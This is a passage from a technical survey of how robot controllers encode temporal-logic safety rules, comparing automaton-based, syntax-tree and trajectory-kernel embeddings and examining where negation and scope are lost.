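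If the zones can overlap, an avoid set can include assignments that would complete the rule. At "Start", the reach set for the path through "Middle" is {b} and {a, b}. DeepLTL's basic definition puts every assignment that leads to any other state in the avoid set, which gives {a}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}, even though the last two complete the whole rule at once. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every other state was too restrictive in practice. They keep an assignment in the avoid set only if it would reduce the estimated value by at least a chosen threshold of 0.4.

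With this trimming, what counts as forbidden depends partly on a learned estimate. "Failed" has no sequence leading out of it, so a careful implementation will always keep the assignments that lead there. The risk is that the value function overestimates a state from which success is possible in principle but unlikely in practice. The assignments leading to that state then drop out of the avoid set.

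### Boolean formulas in place of sets

A set of assignments is a clumsy way to describe a simple condition. If four propositions a, b, c and d can hold in any combination, the set {a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d} amounts to a ∧ ¬c. DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each of these assignments, and its design does not encode the fact that they all contain a. In 2025, Jackermeier and colleagues therefore replaced each set with a short Boolean formula. Finding the shortest one is intractable in general unless P = NP, so their program first builds formulas from templates, such as conjunctions with some propositions negated, and then picks the shortest that matches the set. If none matches, it lists the assignments, joined by "or".

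A graph network then encodes the formula. Each proposition and operator in the syntax tree starts with a learned vector, information passes from children to parents, and the vector at the root represents the formula. The network still has to learn "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't have to learn any temporal operators.

The 2026 version, StructLTL, narrows the task further. Its program uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from circuit design, to find a minimal formula in disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of "ands" over propositions and negated propositions. The encoder follows this structure. It applies the same learned linear map to the vector of every negated proposition, adds up the vectors within each "and" and transforms the sum, then does the same for the "or". The linear map is the function N from the compositionality requirement, restricted to single propositions.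 The design doesn't force N to move a vector far, so training has to establish a clear gap between c and ¬c.

Compilation does not make this last encoding step trivial. Jackermeier and colleagues compared three encoders on formulas that the program had already simplified. When they replaced the specialised encoder with a graph network, learning started quickly but the representations became unstable. A recurrent network that read the formula symbol by symbol fell behind as the training formulas grew more complex.

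In the warehouse environment, where an agent carries crates and vases between regions, the training data also lacks reach formulas that consist of a single negation. The reach formulas in training are single propositions, conjunctions of propositions and combinations of the form p ∧ ¬q. Disjunctions of these appear only among the avoid formulas. A rule consisting only of G¬p, however, compiles to the reach formula ¬p. In training, a lone negation appears only as an avoid formula, in tasks that require the agent to stay where p holds.

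StructLTL also replaces DeepLTL's learned trimming with an exact criterion. The avoid formula covers only assignments that make the rule impossible to satisfy or undo progress along the path. In the running example, the first step becomes "reach b ∧ ¬c, avoid a ∧ ¬b", which again allows finishing early.

Both versions assume that the designer can list the truth assignments that can occur, and they use this list to shorten formulas. If zones never overlap, for example, "a ∧ ¬b" can become "a". A mistake in the list can be dangerous. The interlock G¬(a ∧ b) forbids the arm to move while the guard door is open. If the designer's list leaves out the combination {a, b}, perhaps because it never came up in simulation, then no listed assignment violates the rule, so the avoid formula is empty and the compiled rule forbids nothing.

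### One subgoal at a time

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) present GenZ-LTL, which shows the policy only the current step, as a single truth assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid. The avoid set contains only assignments that lead off every accepting path. In the overlapping version of the running example, the agent can target {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} or {a, b, c}, and it must avoid {a} and {a, c} whichever it chooses.

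In suitable environments, the network needs no input identifying the propositions. Suppose a robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour of zone. The program passes on the readings for the target colour as the "reach" signal. For the "avoid" signal, it takes the smallest distance to any forbidden zone in each direction. "Avoid green until blue" and "avoid red until yellow" then give the network the same kind of input, and all it has to learn about the rule is to approach what the "reach" signal shows and stay away from what the "avoid" signal shows. This works only if the sensor readings split into matching parts for the different propositions and someone supplies a sensible way to merge the forbidden ones. Jackermeier and colleagues could not apply it in their warehouse, where carrying a vase and standing in a region do not produce comparable readings.

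To enforce the avoid set in GenZ-LTL, Guo and colleagues train a second value function to estimate the worst violation ahead, and constrain the policy to avoid violations wherever a safe course exists. They do this instead of using a penalty of −1, which the prospect of a reward can outweigh. If the agent fails to reach its target within a time limit, it switches to another target that would also advance the rule.

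Hiding the later steps can lead the agent into a dead end. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the example of two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but only one has a green square. An agent told to go to blue and then green, but shown only "reach blue", has no reason to prefer the room with both colours. In a similar test by Jackermeier and colleagues, entering a purple zone made all green zones disappear. When the task was to visit both colours, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51 per cent of runs and StructLTL, which is given the later steps, succeeded in 95 per cent.

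The same weakness affects prohibitions that begin later. If the rule is "reach b, then avoid d until c", the agent may choose a b that is surrounded by d, because d is not yet on its avoid list. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can report failure on a rule the agent could have satisfied by choosing different earlier subgoals.

### What exact compilation costs

With n propositions, a direct encoding of GenZ-LTL's subgoal uses n bits for the target and 2^n for the avoid set, one for each truth assignment. The total is 1,034 bits for ten propositions and 1,048,596 for twenty. Physical constraints often mean that far fewer assignments can occur. One of DeepLTL's test environments is a grid with twelve letters as propositions and at most one letter per square, so only 13 of the 4,096 assignments are possible.

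Propositions with continuous parameters, such as "the cube is at position x", are harder to handle. Dividing each of three axes into ten intervals produces 1,000 propositions. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this division by training a small network for each kind of proposition to compute its vector from the coordinates. The network then has to learn how the meaning of "at x" changes as x changes, including where "not at x" begins.

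The automaton can grow even faster, with a worst-case size doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that their method therefore cannot handle some rules. One of their test formulas, with eleven propositions, produces an automaton with 656 states. Ordinary rules require only modest computation. In the warehouse, StructLTL took about 0.35 seconds to build the automaton for a sequence of two subgoals and 0.42 seconds for twelve. It does this once per rule, and each later pass through the policy network takes 0.2 milliseconds.

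DeepLTL also has to list every accepting path, which Abate and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical for complex rules. They instead build automaton states only when the agent reaches them. Each state carries a formula for what remains, obtained by progression, and a second formula for duties that recur. The second is needed because progression never finishes a rule such as GF green, "keep returning to green": after every visit, the same rule remains. For this rule, the second formula is F green. Each time the agent reaches green, the formula resets and a visit to an accepting state is recorded. This method reduces computation, but the network again has to interpret temporal formulas.

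### When the labels are wrong

Exact compilation guarantees only that the automaton responds correctly to the labels it receives. All these methods, from LTL2Action onwards, assume that the labelling function makes no errors. The consequences of an error depend on where in the rule it occurs. For "avoid a until b, then eventually c":

- If the detector misses a, the automaton stays in "Start" although the rule is already broken. The robot carries on and may later register a success.
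- If the detector reports b when b has not happened, the automaton moves to "Middle", where there is nothing to avoid. The robot is then free to enter a for the rest of the run.
- If the detector reports a when a has not happened, the automaton moves to "Failed" and the controller has no sequence left to follow.

A false report of b has a lasting effect because it changes the automaton's state, and the change persists in later steps. If the detector has a 0.001 chance of making this mistake at each step, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one false report in a run of 1,000 steps where b never happens is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Training with the same detector does not fix the problem, because the agent is not penalised for hazards that the detector misses.

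Negation makes silent detector failures especially dangerous. A truth assignment lists what is true and treats everything else as false, so ¬p holds whenever the detector for p reports nothing. If dirt covers the camera used to detect the red zone, the automaton for G¬p records no violation even if the robot enters the zone. Jackermeier and colleagues name the reliance on correct labels as a limitation and suggest learning the labelling function from sensor data or using pretrained models as event detectors. Either approach would need to report "unknown" separately from "false", and the automata described here have no input for "unknown".

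## Encoders that read the formula's text or syntax tree

Some controllers give the formula itself to a network, without using an automaton. This is common for STL because, as *TeLoGraF* notes, STL has no convenient automaton like LTL's. The network receives the formula either as a string of symbols or as a syntax tree, which has one node for each operator and proposition and an edge between each operator and its operands. Both forms contain the same information, but they differ in how much a network must learn to tell what a negation applies to.

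### The minimal pair in five encoders

The simplest encoder learns a vector v for each symbol and adds the vectors up. Researchers call this a bag of tokens, because the sum discards the order. G¬p and ¬Gp both become v(G) + v(¬) + v(p) for every choice of v, so training cannot separate the two rules. The encoder also gives F(a ∧ Fb) the same vector as Fa ∧ Fb, and "a until b" the same vector as "b until a".

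A recurrent network reads a formula one symbol at a time and updates its memory with a learned function g. Starting from memory m, it encodes G¬p as g(g(g(m, G), ¬), p) and ¬Gp as g(g(g(m, ¬), G), p). These encodings differ for almost any g. The usual recurrent networks are the LSTM and the GRU, which learn how much of the memory each new symbol should overwrite.

An ordinary transformer encoder processes all the symbols in parallel and gets their order only from position markers added to their vectors. Without the markers, averaging its outputs would give G¬p and ¬Gp the same vector, as a bag of symbols does. The markers make ¬ in first place a different input from ¬ in second place, so the network can learn to treat them differently. Candussio and colleagues' STL encoder is a 12-layer transformer that reads the formula's text and learns to reproduce similarities computed from trajectories.

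A TreeLSTM works up the syntax tree from the leaves and computes each node's vector from its operator and its children's vectors. For G¬p it applies its learned function for ¬ to the vector of p, then its function for G to the result, and for ¬Gp it applies them in the opposite order. This design is compositional by construction, since the learned function for ¬ is the function N that compositionality requires. But N may give useless results on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

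A graph network also uses the tree, but updates all nodes at once, in rounds. *TeLoGraF* writes the update of a node v, with current vector h(v), as

new h(v) = γ( h(v), ⊕ ψ(h(v), h(u)) ),

where u runs over the children of v. The learned function ψ turns each child's vector into a message, ⊕ combines the messages in a way that ignores their order (a sum, mean or maximum), and the learned function γ merges the result with the node's own vector. After the last round, another order-free operation pools the vectors of all nodes into one embedding.

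Write G[¬] for a G node that has received a message from a ¬ node. The minimal pair then develops as follows.

| Round | Nodes of G¬p | Nodes of ¬Gp |
|---|---|---|
| Start | G, ¬, p | ¬, G, p |
| 1 | G[¬], ¬[p], p | ¬[G], G[p], p |
| 2 | G[¬[p]], ¬[p], p | ¬[G[p]], G[p], p |

Before any message passing, pooling treats each formula as a bag of tokens, so G¬p and ¬Gp get the same vector. *TeLoGraF* uses graph convolutions, which add a node's own vector to its children's with fixed weights, then multiply the result by one shared matrix. After one round, the root nodes of these two trees, G[¬] and ¬[G], are still identical because both are the same sum of G and ¬. That round is enough to separate the rules, but only because their middle nodes, ¬[p] and G[p], differ.

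### Finding the scope

In a tree, each operand is one edge from its operator, however long the operand is. In a string, the end of an operand can be any distance from the operator, and a network has to match brackets to find it. Vaezipoor and colleagues avoid brackets by giving their recurrent encoders the formula in prefix notation, where each operator stands before its operands. F(a ∧ Fb) becomes "F ∧ a F b", and Fa ∧ Fb becomes "∧ F a F b". The end of an operand can then be found by counting instead of matching brackets. The count starts at one, rises by one for every two-place operator and falls by one for every proposition, and the operand ends where the count reaches zero. The first operand of ∧ in "∧ F a F b" therefore ends at a, while the operand of the first F in "F ∧ a F b" runs to the end of the string.

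Recurrent networks can learn such a count, but they do not always do so in training. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*, trained a controller for a simulated car-like robot on rules about three square regions, A, B and C. With an LSTM as the encoder, the controller could not reliably distinguish (FA ∨ GB) ∧ GC from FA ∨ (GB ∧ GC), which differ only in their brackets. The first rule requires the robot to stay in C during C's time window, while the second lets it skip C if it visits A.

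### Can a graph network tell any two trees apart?

*TeLoGraF* argues that it can, using the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a classical procedure for comparing graphs. The test gives each node a colour according to its label. In every round, each node receives a new colour that encodes its old one together with the collection of its neighbours' colours. If the two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have each colour, they are different graphs. This is message passing with a perfect code in place of the learned functions, and the fragments in the table above are such colours. The argument then has two steps:

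1. Graph networks are at most as good at distinguishing graphs as the Weisfeiler–Leman test, as Xu and colleagues proved in 2018.
2. The test distinguishes any two different trees, according to a 2020 thesis by Sandra Kiefer.

The paper concludes that a graph network can distinguish any two formulas with different syntax trees. This does not follow as stated, because "at most" gives an upper bound on what the network can distinguish, and the conclusion needs a lower bound. Xu and colleagues also give a lower bound, but only for networks whose update and pooling functions never map two different collections to the same vector. They show that standard graph convolutions, which TeLoGraF uses, do not always meet this condition. The conclusion is therefore unproved for TeLoGraF's network, though it holds for a suitably built one.

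The network also needs enough rounds of message passing. For example, ¬F¬G¬p is equivalent to G¬p ("never p"), and ¬G¬F¬p is equivalent to ¬Gp ("not always p"). After one round, both trees consist of the same nodes, written here with their children in brackets: ¬[F], F[¬], ¬[G], G[¬], ¬[p] and p. An encoder that then pools all nodes gives both formulas the same vector, whatever its weights. A second round separates them, and TeLoGraF has four layers, but for any fixed number of layers, there are longer formulas of this kind that differ in meaning and still get the same vector.

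A more serious gap is that the argument concerns only what the network could do with some choice of weights. With all weights at zero, the same architecture maps every rule to the same vector. Training may find weights that separate the rules in the training data but barely separate other rules.

Even a perfect version of the argument would show only that different trees get different embeddings. This rules out invariance, because equivalent rules such as ¬Gp and F¬p have different trees and so would get different embeddings. The policy would then have to learn separately that they call for the same behaviour. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *GraF-VTA* for a planner that reads syntax trees, and add an embedding of the rule's automaton as a second input. On 128 robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 62.5 per cent with or without the added embedding. Adding it improved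 results on partially ordered goals and worsened them on two other kinds of task, but each configuration used only one random seed.

### Comparisons between encoders

Comparisons of text and syntax-tree encoders began outside robotics. In 2018, Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to judge whether one propositional formula follows from another. Tree-structured networks did better than LSTMs, and a network that evaluated the formulas in many random "possible worlds" did best.

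The early comparison for controllers is in LTL2Action, where Vaezipoor and colleagues trained agents on a 7 × 7 grid of letters. The formula encoder was either a GRU or a graph network of about the same size, and both versions used progression to remove finished parts of the formula. "Partially ordered" tasks require several sequences of letters, which the agent can interleave in any way. "Avoidance" tasks add letters that the agent must avoid until it reaches the next required letter. The agents were then tested on formulas with deeper nesting (sequences of 15 letters instead of at most 5, or 6 instead of 3) and formulas with more sequences joined by "and". The table gives the average total reward, where 1 means that the agent always completed the task and −1 that it always broke the rule.

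| Task and encoder | As in training | Deeper nesting | More sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Avoidance, GRU | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Partially ordered, graph network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Partially ordered, GRU | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

The graph network has a large advantage only on more deeply nested formulas, which fits the idea that scope is easier to find in a tree. But part of the advantage may arise because the graph network never has to process the full length of the formula, whereas the GRU reads all of it at every step. The graph encoder runs eight rounds and passes on only the root's vector, so anything more than eight edges below the root has no effect. In F(a ∧ F(b ∧ …)), each further letter lies two levels deeper, so the vector can reflect at most the first four letters of a 15-letter sequence. As the agent finishes letters,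 progression moves the later ones up into range.

Hashimoto and colleagues compared three encoders in two set-ups. In the first, the controller received a single vector for the rule. In the second, it also had attention, meaning that at each step it could draw on the separate vector of every symbol or node. The percentages are the share of test rules that the controller satisfied.

| Encoder | Single vector | With attention |
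|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 62 | 91 |
| Graph network | 89 | 70 |
| TreeLSTM | 92 | 93 |

Attention nearly closed the gap between the LSTM and the TreeLSTM. This suggests that much of the LSTM's weaker performance came from compressing the rule into one vector, because a controller with attention does not depend on that vector alone.

The ranking also changed on unfamiliar rules. When the rule was a single G or F about one region, the LSTM with attention succeeded every time, but the TreeLSTM with attention succeeded only 32 per cent of the time. These rules are simpler than anything in training, where every formula had three regions and two connectives. An encoder built around the tree can therefore depend heavily on the tree shapes it was trained on. Graph networks have had trouble too. As described earlier, the one Jackermeier and colleagues tested on short Boolean formulas learned quickly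 but became unstable.

*TeLoGraF* contains the largest comparison of encoders for STL. It covers five simulated environments, from a point moving on a plane to a robot arm, with 40,000 specifications in each. A program generated the formulas from four templates: reach one goal, reach some subset of goals, reach goals in a fixed order, and reach goals in a partial order. The researchers trained the same trajectory generator with each of four encoders, a GRU, a transformer, a TreeLSTM and a graph network. They used 80 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing.

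All four encoders satisfied close to 100 per cent of the training rules. On unseen rules, the graph network and the TreeLSTM did about equally well and outperformed the GRU and the transformer, mainly on ordered and partially ordered goals. Even the graph network did much worse on unseen rules than on training rules. In the Dubins car simulation, it satisfied 97 per cent of training rules and 45 per cent of unseen ones.

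The paper takes the near-perfect training scores as a sign that every encoder can distinguish different formulas. That inference is weak, because each formula contains the randomly drawn coordinates and sizes of its objects. In the environments with continuous positions, these numbers would identify almost every training rule even in an unordered bag of nodes, so a network could match rules to demonstrations without using the order of the operators. The scores on unseen rules are better evidence of whether the encoders capture structure.

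Even these scores are generous as a measure of safety. For each rule, the generator produces 1,024 trajectories, and a program uses the original formula to compute their robustness and keeps the most robust one. An encoder that garbles a rule can therefore still pass if one trajectory happens to satisfy it. In *GraF-VTA*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues report that their planner, replanning as it went, satisfied 64 per cent of the rules in the Dubins environment with 1,024 candidates but 17 per cent with one.

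*TeLoGraF* also tests how encoders handle changes to a rule that leave its meaning the same. The researchers took unseen rules and duplicated operands of "and" and "or", for example turning A ∧ B into A ∧ B ∧ B. All encoders did worse with more duplicates, but the two tree-based ones lost less. In most cases, they did better on the altered rules than the GRU and the transformer did on the originals. The researchers attribute the tree-based encoders' strength partly to the fact that they ignore the order of operands, so A ∨ B and B ∨ A give the same vector.

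This advantage comes from the architecture and does not show that the network has learned logic. A graph network that combined messages and pooled nodes by taking the maximum would pass the duplication test exactly even with random weights, because repeating a vector does not change the maximum. The test also does not show whether the embeddings preserve negation.

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving STL rules to a large pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The model flew a simulated quadcopter and received each rule either through a graph encoder based on TeLoGraF's or as text appended to the instruction. On rules seen in training, the graph version satisfied 82.0 per cent and the text version 66.5 per cent. On rules with new thresholds and time bounds, the graph version satisfied 74.8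 per cent, the text version 70.1 per cent, and the base model, which received no rule, 50.0 per cent. Text therefore gave most of the graph encoder's improvement over the base model on new rules.

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), compares temporal-logic graphs with ordinary English. On TeLoGraF's robot-arm tasks, the graph raised success from 37.0 to 48.4 per cent. On CALVIN, a test of household-style manipulation, it lowered the average number of tasks completed in a row from 3.5 to 2.7 out of five. After extra pretraining with graphs, the average rose to 3.8. A pretrained language model has not been trained on graph vectors, so the explicit structure helps only after the model has been trained to use the graphs.

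### What the training formulas contain

None of these comparisons contrasts G¬p with ¬Gp, because *TeLoGraF* generates its formulas from four templates that put ¬ only immediately before atomic propositions. STL's grammar allows ¬ in front of any formula, but the templates use it only in the obstacle clause G¬O ("never touch object O") and the ordering clause ¬O U Q ("avoid O until reaching Q"). The data therefore contain neither ¬GO nor F¬O, the equivalent formula with the negation moved inwards.

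LTL2Action's training formulas are narrower still. The partially ordered tasks contain no negation. In the avoidance tasks, ¬ applies only to single propositions on the left of an "until", as in ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)). Neither grammar contains G, and progression cannot introduce it because progression adds no temporal operator that the formula lacks. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate their method with "go to red, then green, and never touch blue", and their poster uses "get wood while avoiding lava", but the training grammars can generate neither formula.

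The reward scheme is a likely reason. Once the agent has the wood, F wood ∧ G¬lava progresses to G¬lava, for which the agent can never receive the reward of 1. It can receive that reward for "avoid lava until you have the wood", but this task allows it to step into lava afterwards.

The table collects the cases, with p standing for "x is at least c" in the last row.

| Training formulas of | Position of ¬ | G¬p | ¬Gp | F¬p |
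|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaezipoor and colleagues | before propositions, left of "until" | absent | absent | absent |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | none | absent | absent | absent |
| *TeLoGraF* | before objects, under G or left of "until" | present | absent | absent |
| Wang and colleagues | none | as G(x ≤ c) | absent | as F(x ≤ c) |

An operator that never occurs in training leaves part of the network untrained. Hashimoto and colleagues reserve an input for ¬, but it is zero in every training formula, so the weights that multiply it receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. If someone later gives the controller a rule with a negation, the rule's embedding will depend on those random values. The same would happen with G in LTL2Action.

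TeLoGraF trains its weights for ¬ only on negated objects. Some errors on other negated rules would be more dangerous than others. Confusing ¬GO with G¬O, which appears in the training data, would only make the robot too cautious. But ¬FO, "never reach O", is equivalent to G¬O and contains FO, which always means "go to O" in the training data. An encoder that relies on the FO fragment would send the robot to the hazard. Pushing negations inwards before encoding solves this case, because ¬FO becomes G¬O. It doesn't solve ¬GO, which becomes F¬O, another form missing from the data.

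The templates do vary the scope of other operators. LTL2Action's partially ordered tasks include both F(a ∧ Fb) and Fa ∧ Fb, and so do TeLoGraF's rules if time bounds are ignored. Good scores on these tasks are therefore evidence that the encoders can learn the scope of F. Wang and colleagues also include both FG and GF among their 90 templates. Their propositions compare a coordinate of the drone with a threshold, so reversing the comparison expresses negation. "Never above two metres" and "not always above two metres" become G(z ≤ 2) and F(z ≤ 2), apart from the boundary case. Their encoder is therefore trained on both meanings, although never on the symbol ¬. The published satisfaction rates are averages over many rules, so they do not show how often the policy confuses such a pair.

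The missing formulas would be easy to add to a generator, but successful demonstrations alone would not be enough to teach the difference between G¬p and ¬Gp. Every trajectory that satisfies G¬p also satisfies ¬Gp, so if the demonstrations for both rules avoid p, nothing in them trains the network to separate the rules. A trajectory that crosses p once helps distinguish them because it violates G¬p but satisfies ¬Gp. Wang and colleagues provide a similar contrast by training on matched pairs of flights, one that satisfies the rule and one that violates it. Imitating only satisfying flights gave 61.7 per cent satisfaction on the training rules, and adding the matched pairs raised it to 82.0 per cent.

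## Embeddings computed from how trajectories satisfy the rule

The encoders discussed so far start from a rule's notation and have to learn its meaning in training. Researchers at the University of Trieste instead compute a rule's vector from its meaning, by evaluating the STL rule on a fixed sample of trajectories and building the vector from the results. Two rules get similar vectors if the same trajectories satisfy and violate them, even if the rules are written very differently. *A kernel function for Signal Temporal Logic formulae* (Bortolussi, Gallo and Nenzi, 2020) introduced the method, and *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) developed the version that later work builds on.

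### The STL kernel

Take n sample trajectories ξ₁, …, ξₙ. The raw vector of a rule φ lists its robustness on each of them:

r(φ) = (ρ(φ, ξ₁), …, ρ(φ, ξₙ)).

To compare two rules, multiply their vectors entry by entry and average the products. The result estimates the STL kernel,

k(φ, ψ) = ∫ ρ(φ, ξ) ρ(ψ, ξ) dμ₀(ξ),

where μ₀ is the probability distribution that generates the trajectories. The kernel is positive when the two rules tend to succeed and fail together, and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. Dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors gives their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.

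The designer chooses μ₀. Bortolussi and colleagues used a generator that picks a random starting value and a random total amount of movement, spreads the movement over 100 steps, and reverses direction with probability 0.1 at each step. This makes simple trajectories more likely than complicated ones. They drew 10,000 trajectories and used the kernel to predict how well a system would satisfy a new rule from how well it satisfied other rules, without running it again. For single trajectories, more than 96 per cent of their predictions of whether the rule held were correct.

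For the three traces from the start of this discussion (no hazard, one hazard, hazard at every step), the raw vector of G¬p is (1, −0.5, −0.8) and that of ¬Gp is (3, 2, −0.2), so their cosine similarity is 0.44. Without the one-hazard trace, the similarity rises to 0.82.

### Negation and conjunction on raw vectors

The robustness clauses apply to each entry of the vectors. Negation flips the sign of every entry, "and" takes the smaller of the two entries in each position, and "or" takes the larger. The functions N and C that compositionality requires therefore exist and need no training. For example, Fp is the negation of G¬p, so its vector is (−1, 0.5, 0.8).

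The embedding also preserves scope. Let a be "the arm is moving" and b be "the guard door is open", and suppose that on some trajectory a has robustness 2 and b has robustness −1. Then ¬(a ∧ b) gets −min(2, −1) = 1, while (¬a) ∧ b gets min(−2, −1) = −2. The entries have opposite signs, as they should, because the first formula is true and the second is false when the door is shut.

Temporal operators need more information than r(φ) contains. The robustness of Gφ depends on the robustness of φ at later moments, but r(φ) records only its value at the start of each trajectory. With an entry for every trajectory and every moment, the robustness of Gφ could be computed by taking the minimum over G's time window. Bortolussi and colleagues tried such a "timed" kernel, but it improved their predictions by less than 10 per cent and took five times as long to train. Later papers use the untimed version.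 Its embedding of G¬p is exact in the sense that a program computes it from the formula, but nobody can compute it from the embedding of ¬p.

These embeddings are nearly invariant to rewriting a rule in an equivalent form. Rewriting ¬Fp as G¬p, or ¬¬φ as φ, leaves every entry of the vector unchanged. But some equivalent rules get different vectors. "x ≥ 1 or not x ≥ 1" and "x ≥ 5 or not x ≥ 5" are both always true, but their robustness values are |x − 1| and |x − 5|. Recording only +1 for "satisfied" and −1 for "violated" would remove this difference, but it would also discard the margin by which each trajectory satisfies or violates the rule.

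Separation depends on the sample, as it did for the modal-logic embeddings described earlier.

### What compression loses

A vector with 10,000 entries is an unwieldy input to a policy. *stl2vec* (Saveri, Nenzi and colleagues, 2024) shortens it with kernel principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of training formulas varies most and keeps only a rule's coordinates along those directions. For 1,000 random formulas about three signals, ten directions account for more than 95 per cent of the variance.

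The first coordinate closely tracks the rule's median robustness, which is roughly how easily a typical trajectory satisfies the rule. The next three, one per signal, reflect how much the rule's robustness varies between trajectories, and the three after that reflect how much each signal matters to the rule. None of the coordinates that Saveri and colleagues can explain corresponds to the order of operators or the position of a negation.

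They give the coordinates of a contradiction, G(x ≥ 0) ∧ F(x < 0), and a tautology, G(x ≥ 0) ∨ F(x ≤ 0). Apart from the boundary case x = 0, each is the negation of the other, so their raw vectors are exact opposites. Their first two compressed coordinates are (−0.0636, 0.0025) and (0.0593, 0.0058). The first roughly flips its sign, but the second does not. One reason is that the method subtracts the average training vector before it projects. If v is the projection of r(φ) and m is the projection of that average, then φ lands at v − m and ¬φ lands at −v − m. With the plain kernel, this gives

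e(¬φ) = −e(φ) − 2m.

Negation therefore remains easy to compute after this kind of compression, because the offset 2m is the same for every rule.

Conjunction is harder to preserve under compression. Suppose we compress each vector to its average. Let a be a statement that holds by a margin of 1 on half the sample and fails by a margin of 1 on the other half. Then a and ¬a both average 0. The average of a ∧ a is also 0, but ¬a ∧ a fails everywhere by 1 and averages −1. No function C can compute both results, because it would have to map the same inputs, 0 and 0, to both 0 and −1. Keeping more coordinates makes such collisions rarer, but conjunction is a coordinate-wise minimum, which needs the individual entries, and compression mixes them.

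The share of variance kept is also a poor measure of how useful the vector is to a network. Saveri and colleagues trained a network to generate runs of an epidemic model that satisfy a rule, giving the network only the rule's embedding. For each of 300 test rules, they measured the share of generated runs that satisfied the rule.

| Input to the generator | Median share of runs satisfying the rule |
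|---|---|
| 10 coordinates | 83% |
| 50 coordinates | 91% |
| 250 coordinates | 95% |
| Uncompressed kernel vector, 1,000 entries | 73% |
| No rule (ordinary simulation) | 52% |

Going from 10 coordinates to 250 adds less than 5 per cent of the variance but cuts the median failures by more than two thirds. The uncompressed vector did worse, probably, according to the paper, because its redundant information hindered the network. Even the 250-coordinate version failed on many rules. For a quarter of the rules, at most 19 per cent of the generated runs complied; the corresponding figure for ordinary simulation was 23 per cent.

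### When hazards are rare in the sample

How far apart G¬p and ¬Gp lie depends on how often the sampled trajectories enter the red zone. Suppose that each trajectory has T steps and that the robot is in the zone at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps. Score a rule +1 on a trajectory that satisfies it and −1 on one that violates it, as *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae* does for propositional formulas. The two rules agree in two cases:

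- with probability (1 − q)^T there is no hazard, and both rules are true;
- with probability q^T there is a hazard at every step, and both rules are false.

They therefore agree with probability A = (1 − q)^T + q^T, and their similarity is A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1. For T = 10 and q = 0.01, A is 0.904 and the similarity is 0.81. With the same T and q = 0.001, the similarity is 0.98.

At these rates, ¬Gp forbids almost nothing. With q = 0.01, a trajectory violates it with probability 10⁻²⁰, so it has the same vector as "true" in any sample that anyone could collect. The rarer the hazard is in the sample, the closer the prohibition's vector is to that of ¬Gp. If only one trajectory in 100,000 contains a hazard, a sample of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the prohibition and ¬Gp have identical vectors.

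Such closeness can cause a system to drop the rule altogether. In *Guided by Stars*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) build a vocabulary of STL formulas for classifying time series, and keep a new formula only if its robustness vector differs enough from those already in the set. If the sample contains few hazards, such a filter could discard the prohibition as a duplicate of ¬Gp.

Using robustness instead of truth values helps somewhat. On a run without hazards, G¬p gets the smallest margin and ¬Gp the largest, so the vectors differ even where the truth values match. This is why the similarity in the small example was 0.82 rather than 1 without the one-hazard trace. But Bortolussi and colleagues got better predictions after squashing the margin of each comparison into the range from −1 to 1 with tanh, which stops extreme values from dominating. stl2vec also squashes margins this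 way. If p means "less than one metre from the machine", a robot that stays between four and six metres away has a smallest margin of 3 metres and a largest of 5. tanh turns these into 0.995 and 0.9999, so both rules score about 1 and most of the extra separation is lost.

When Bortolussi and colleagues predicted the probability that a system satisfies a rule, the median absolute error was only 0.003, but the relative errors were largest for rules whose true probability was close to zero. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, the error was more than 80 times the true value. The rule "eventually enter the red zone" would have a probability close to zero for any reasonably safe robot.

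### Sampling more hazards

One remedy is to choose a μ₀ whose trajectories enter the red zone more often. Saveri and colleagues note that users can replace μ₀, and they suggest using the distribution that generated the problem's data. For safety rules, this could make the problem worse, because a well-behaved robot's own runs contain very few hazards.

Some evidence favors a broad sample. Bortolussi and colleagues compared a kernel based on μ₀ with kernels built from the trajectories of three simulated stochastic systems. The μ₀ kernel gave better predictions even for those systems. Their explanation is that a broad sample is likely to include some trajectories on which two similar formulas have very different robustness. The system-specific kernel did worst for the system whose trajectories were most alike.

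Hazards that occur too often also cause trouble. The table continues the calculation for T = 10 and adds G¬p′, which prohibits a second hazard that is independent of the first and equally frequent. If a is the share of runs without a given hazard, the similarity of the two prohibitions is (2a − 1)².

| Hazard probability per step | Runs without the hazard | G¬p and ¬Gp | G¬p and G¬p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
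| 0.001 | 99.0% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.067 | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | −0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

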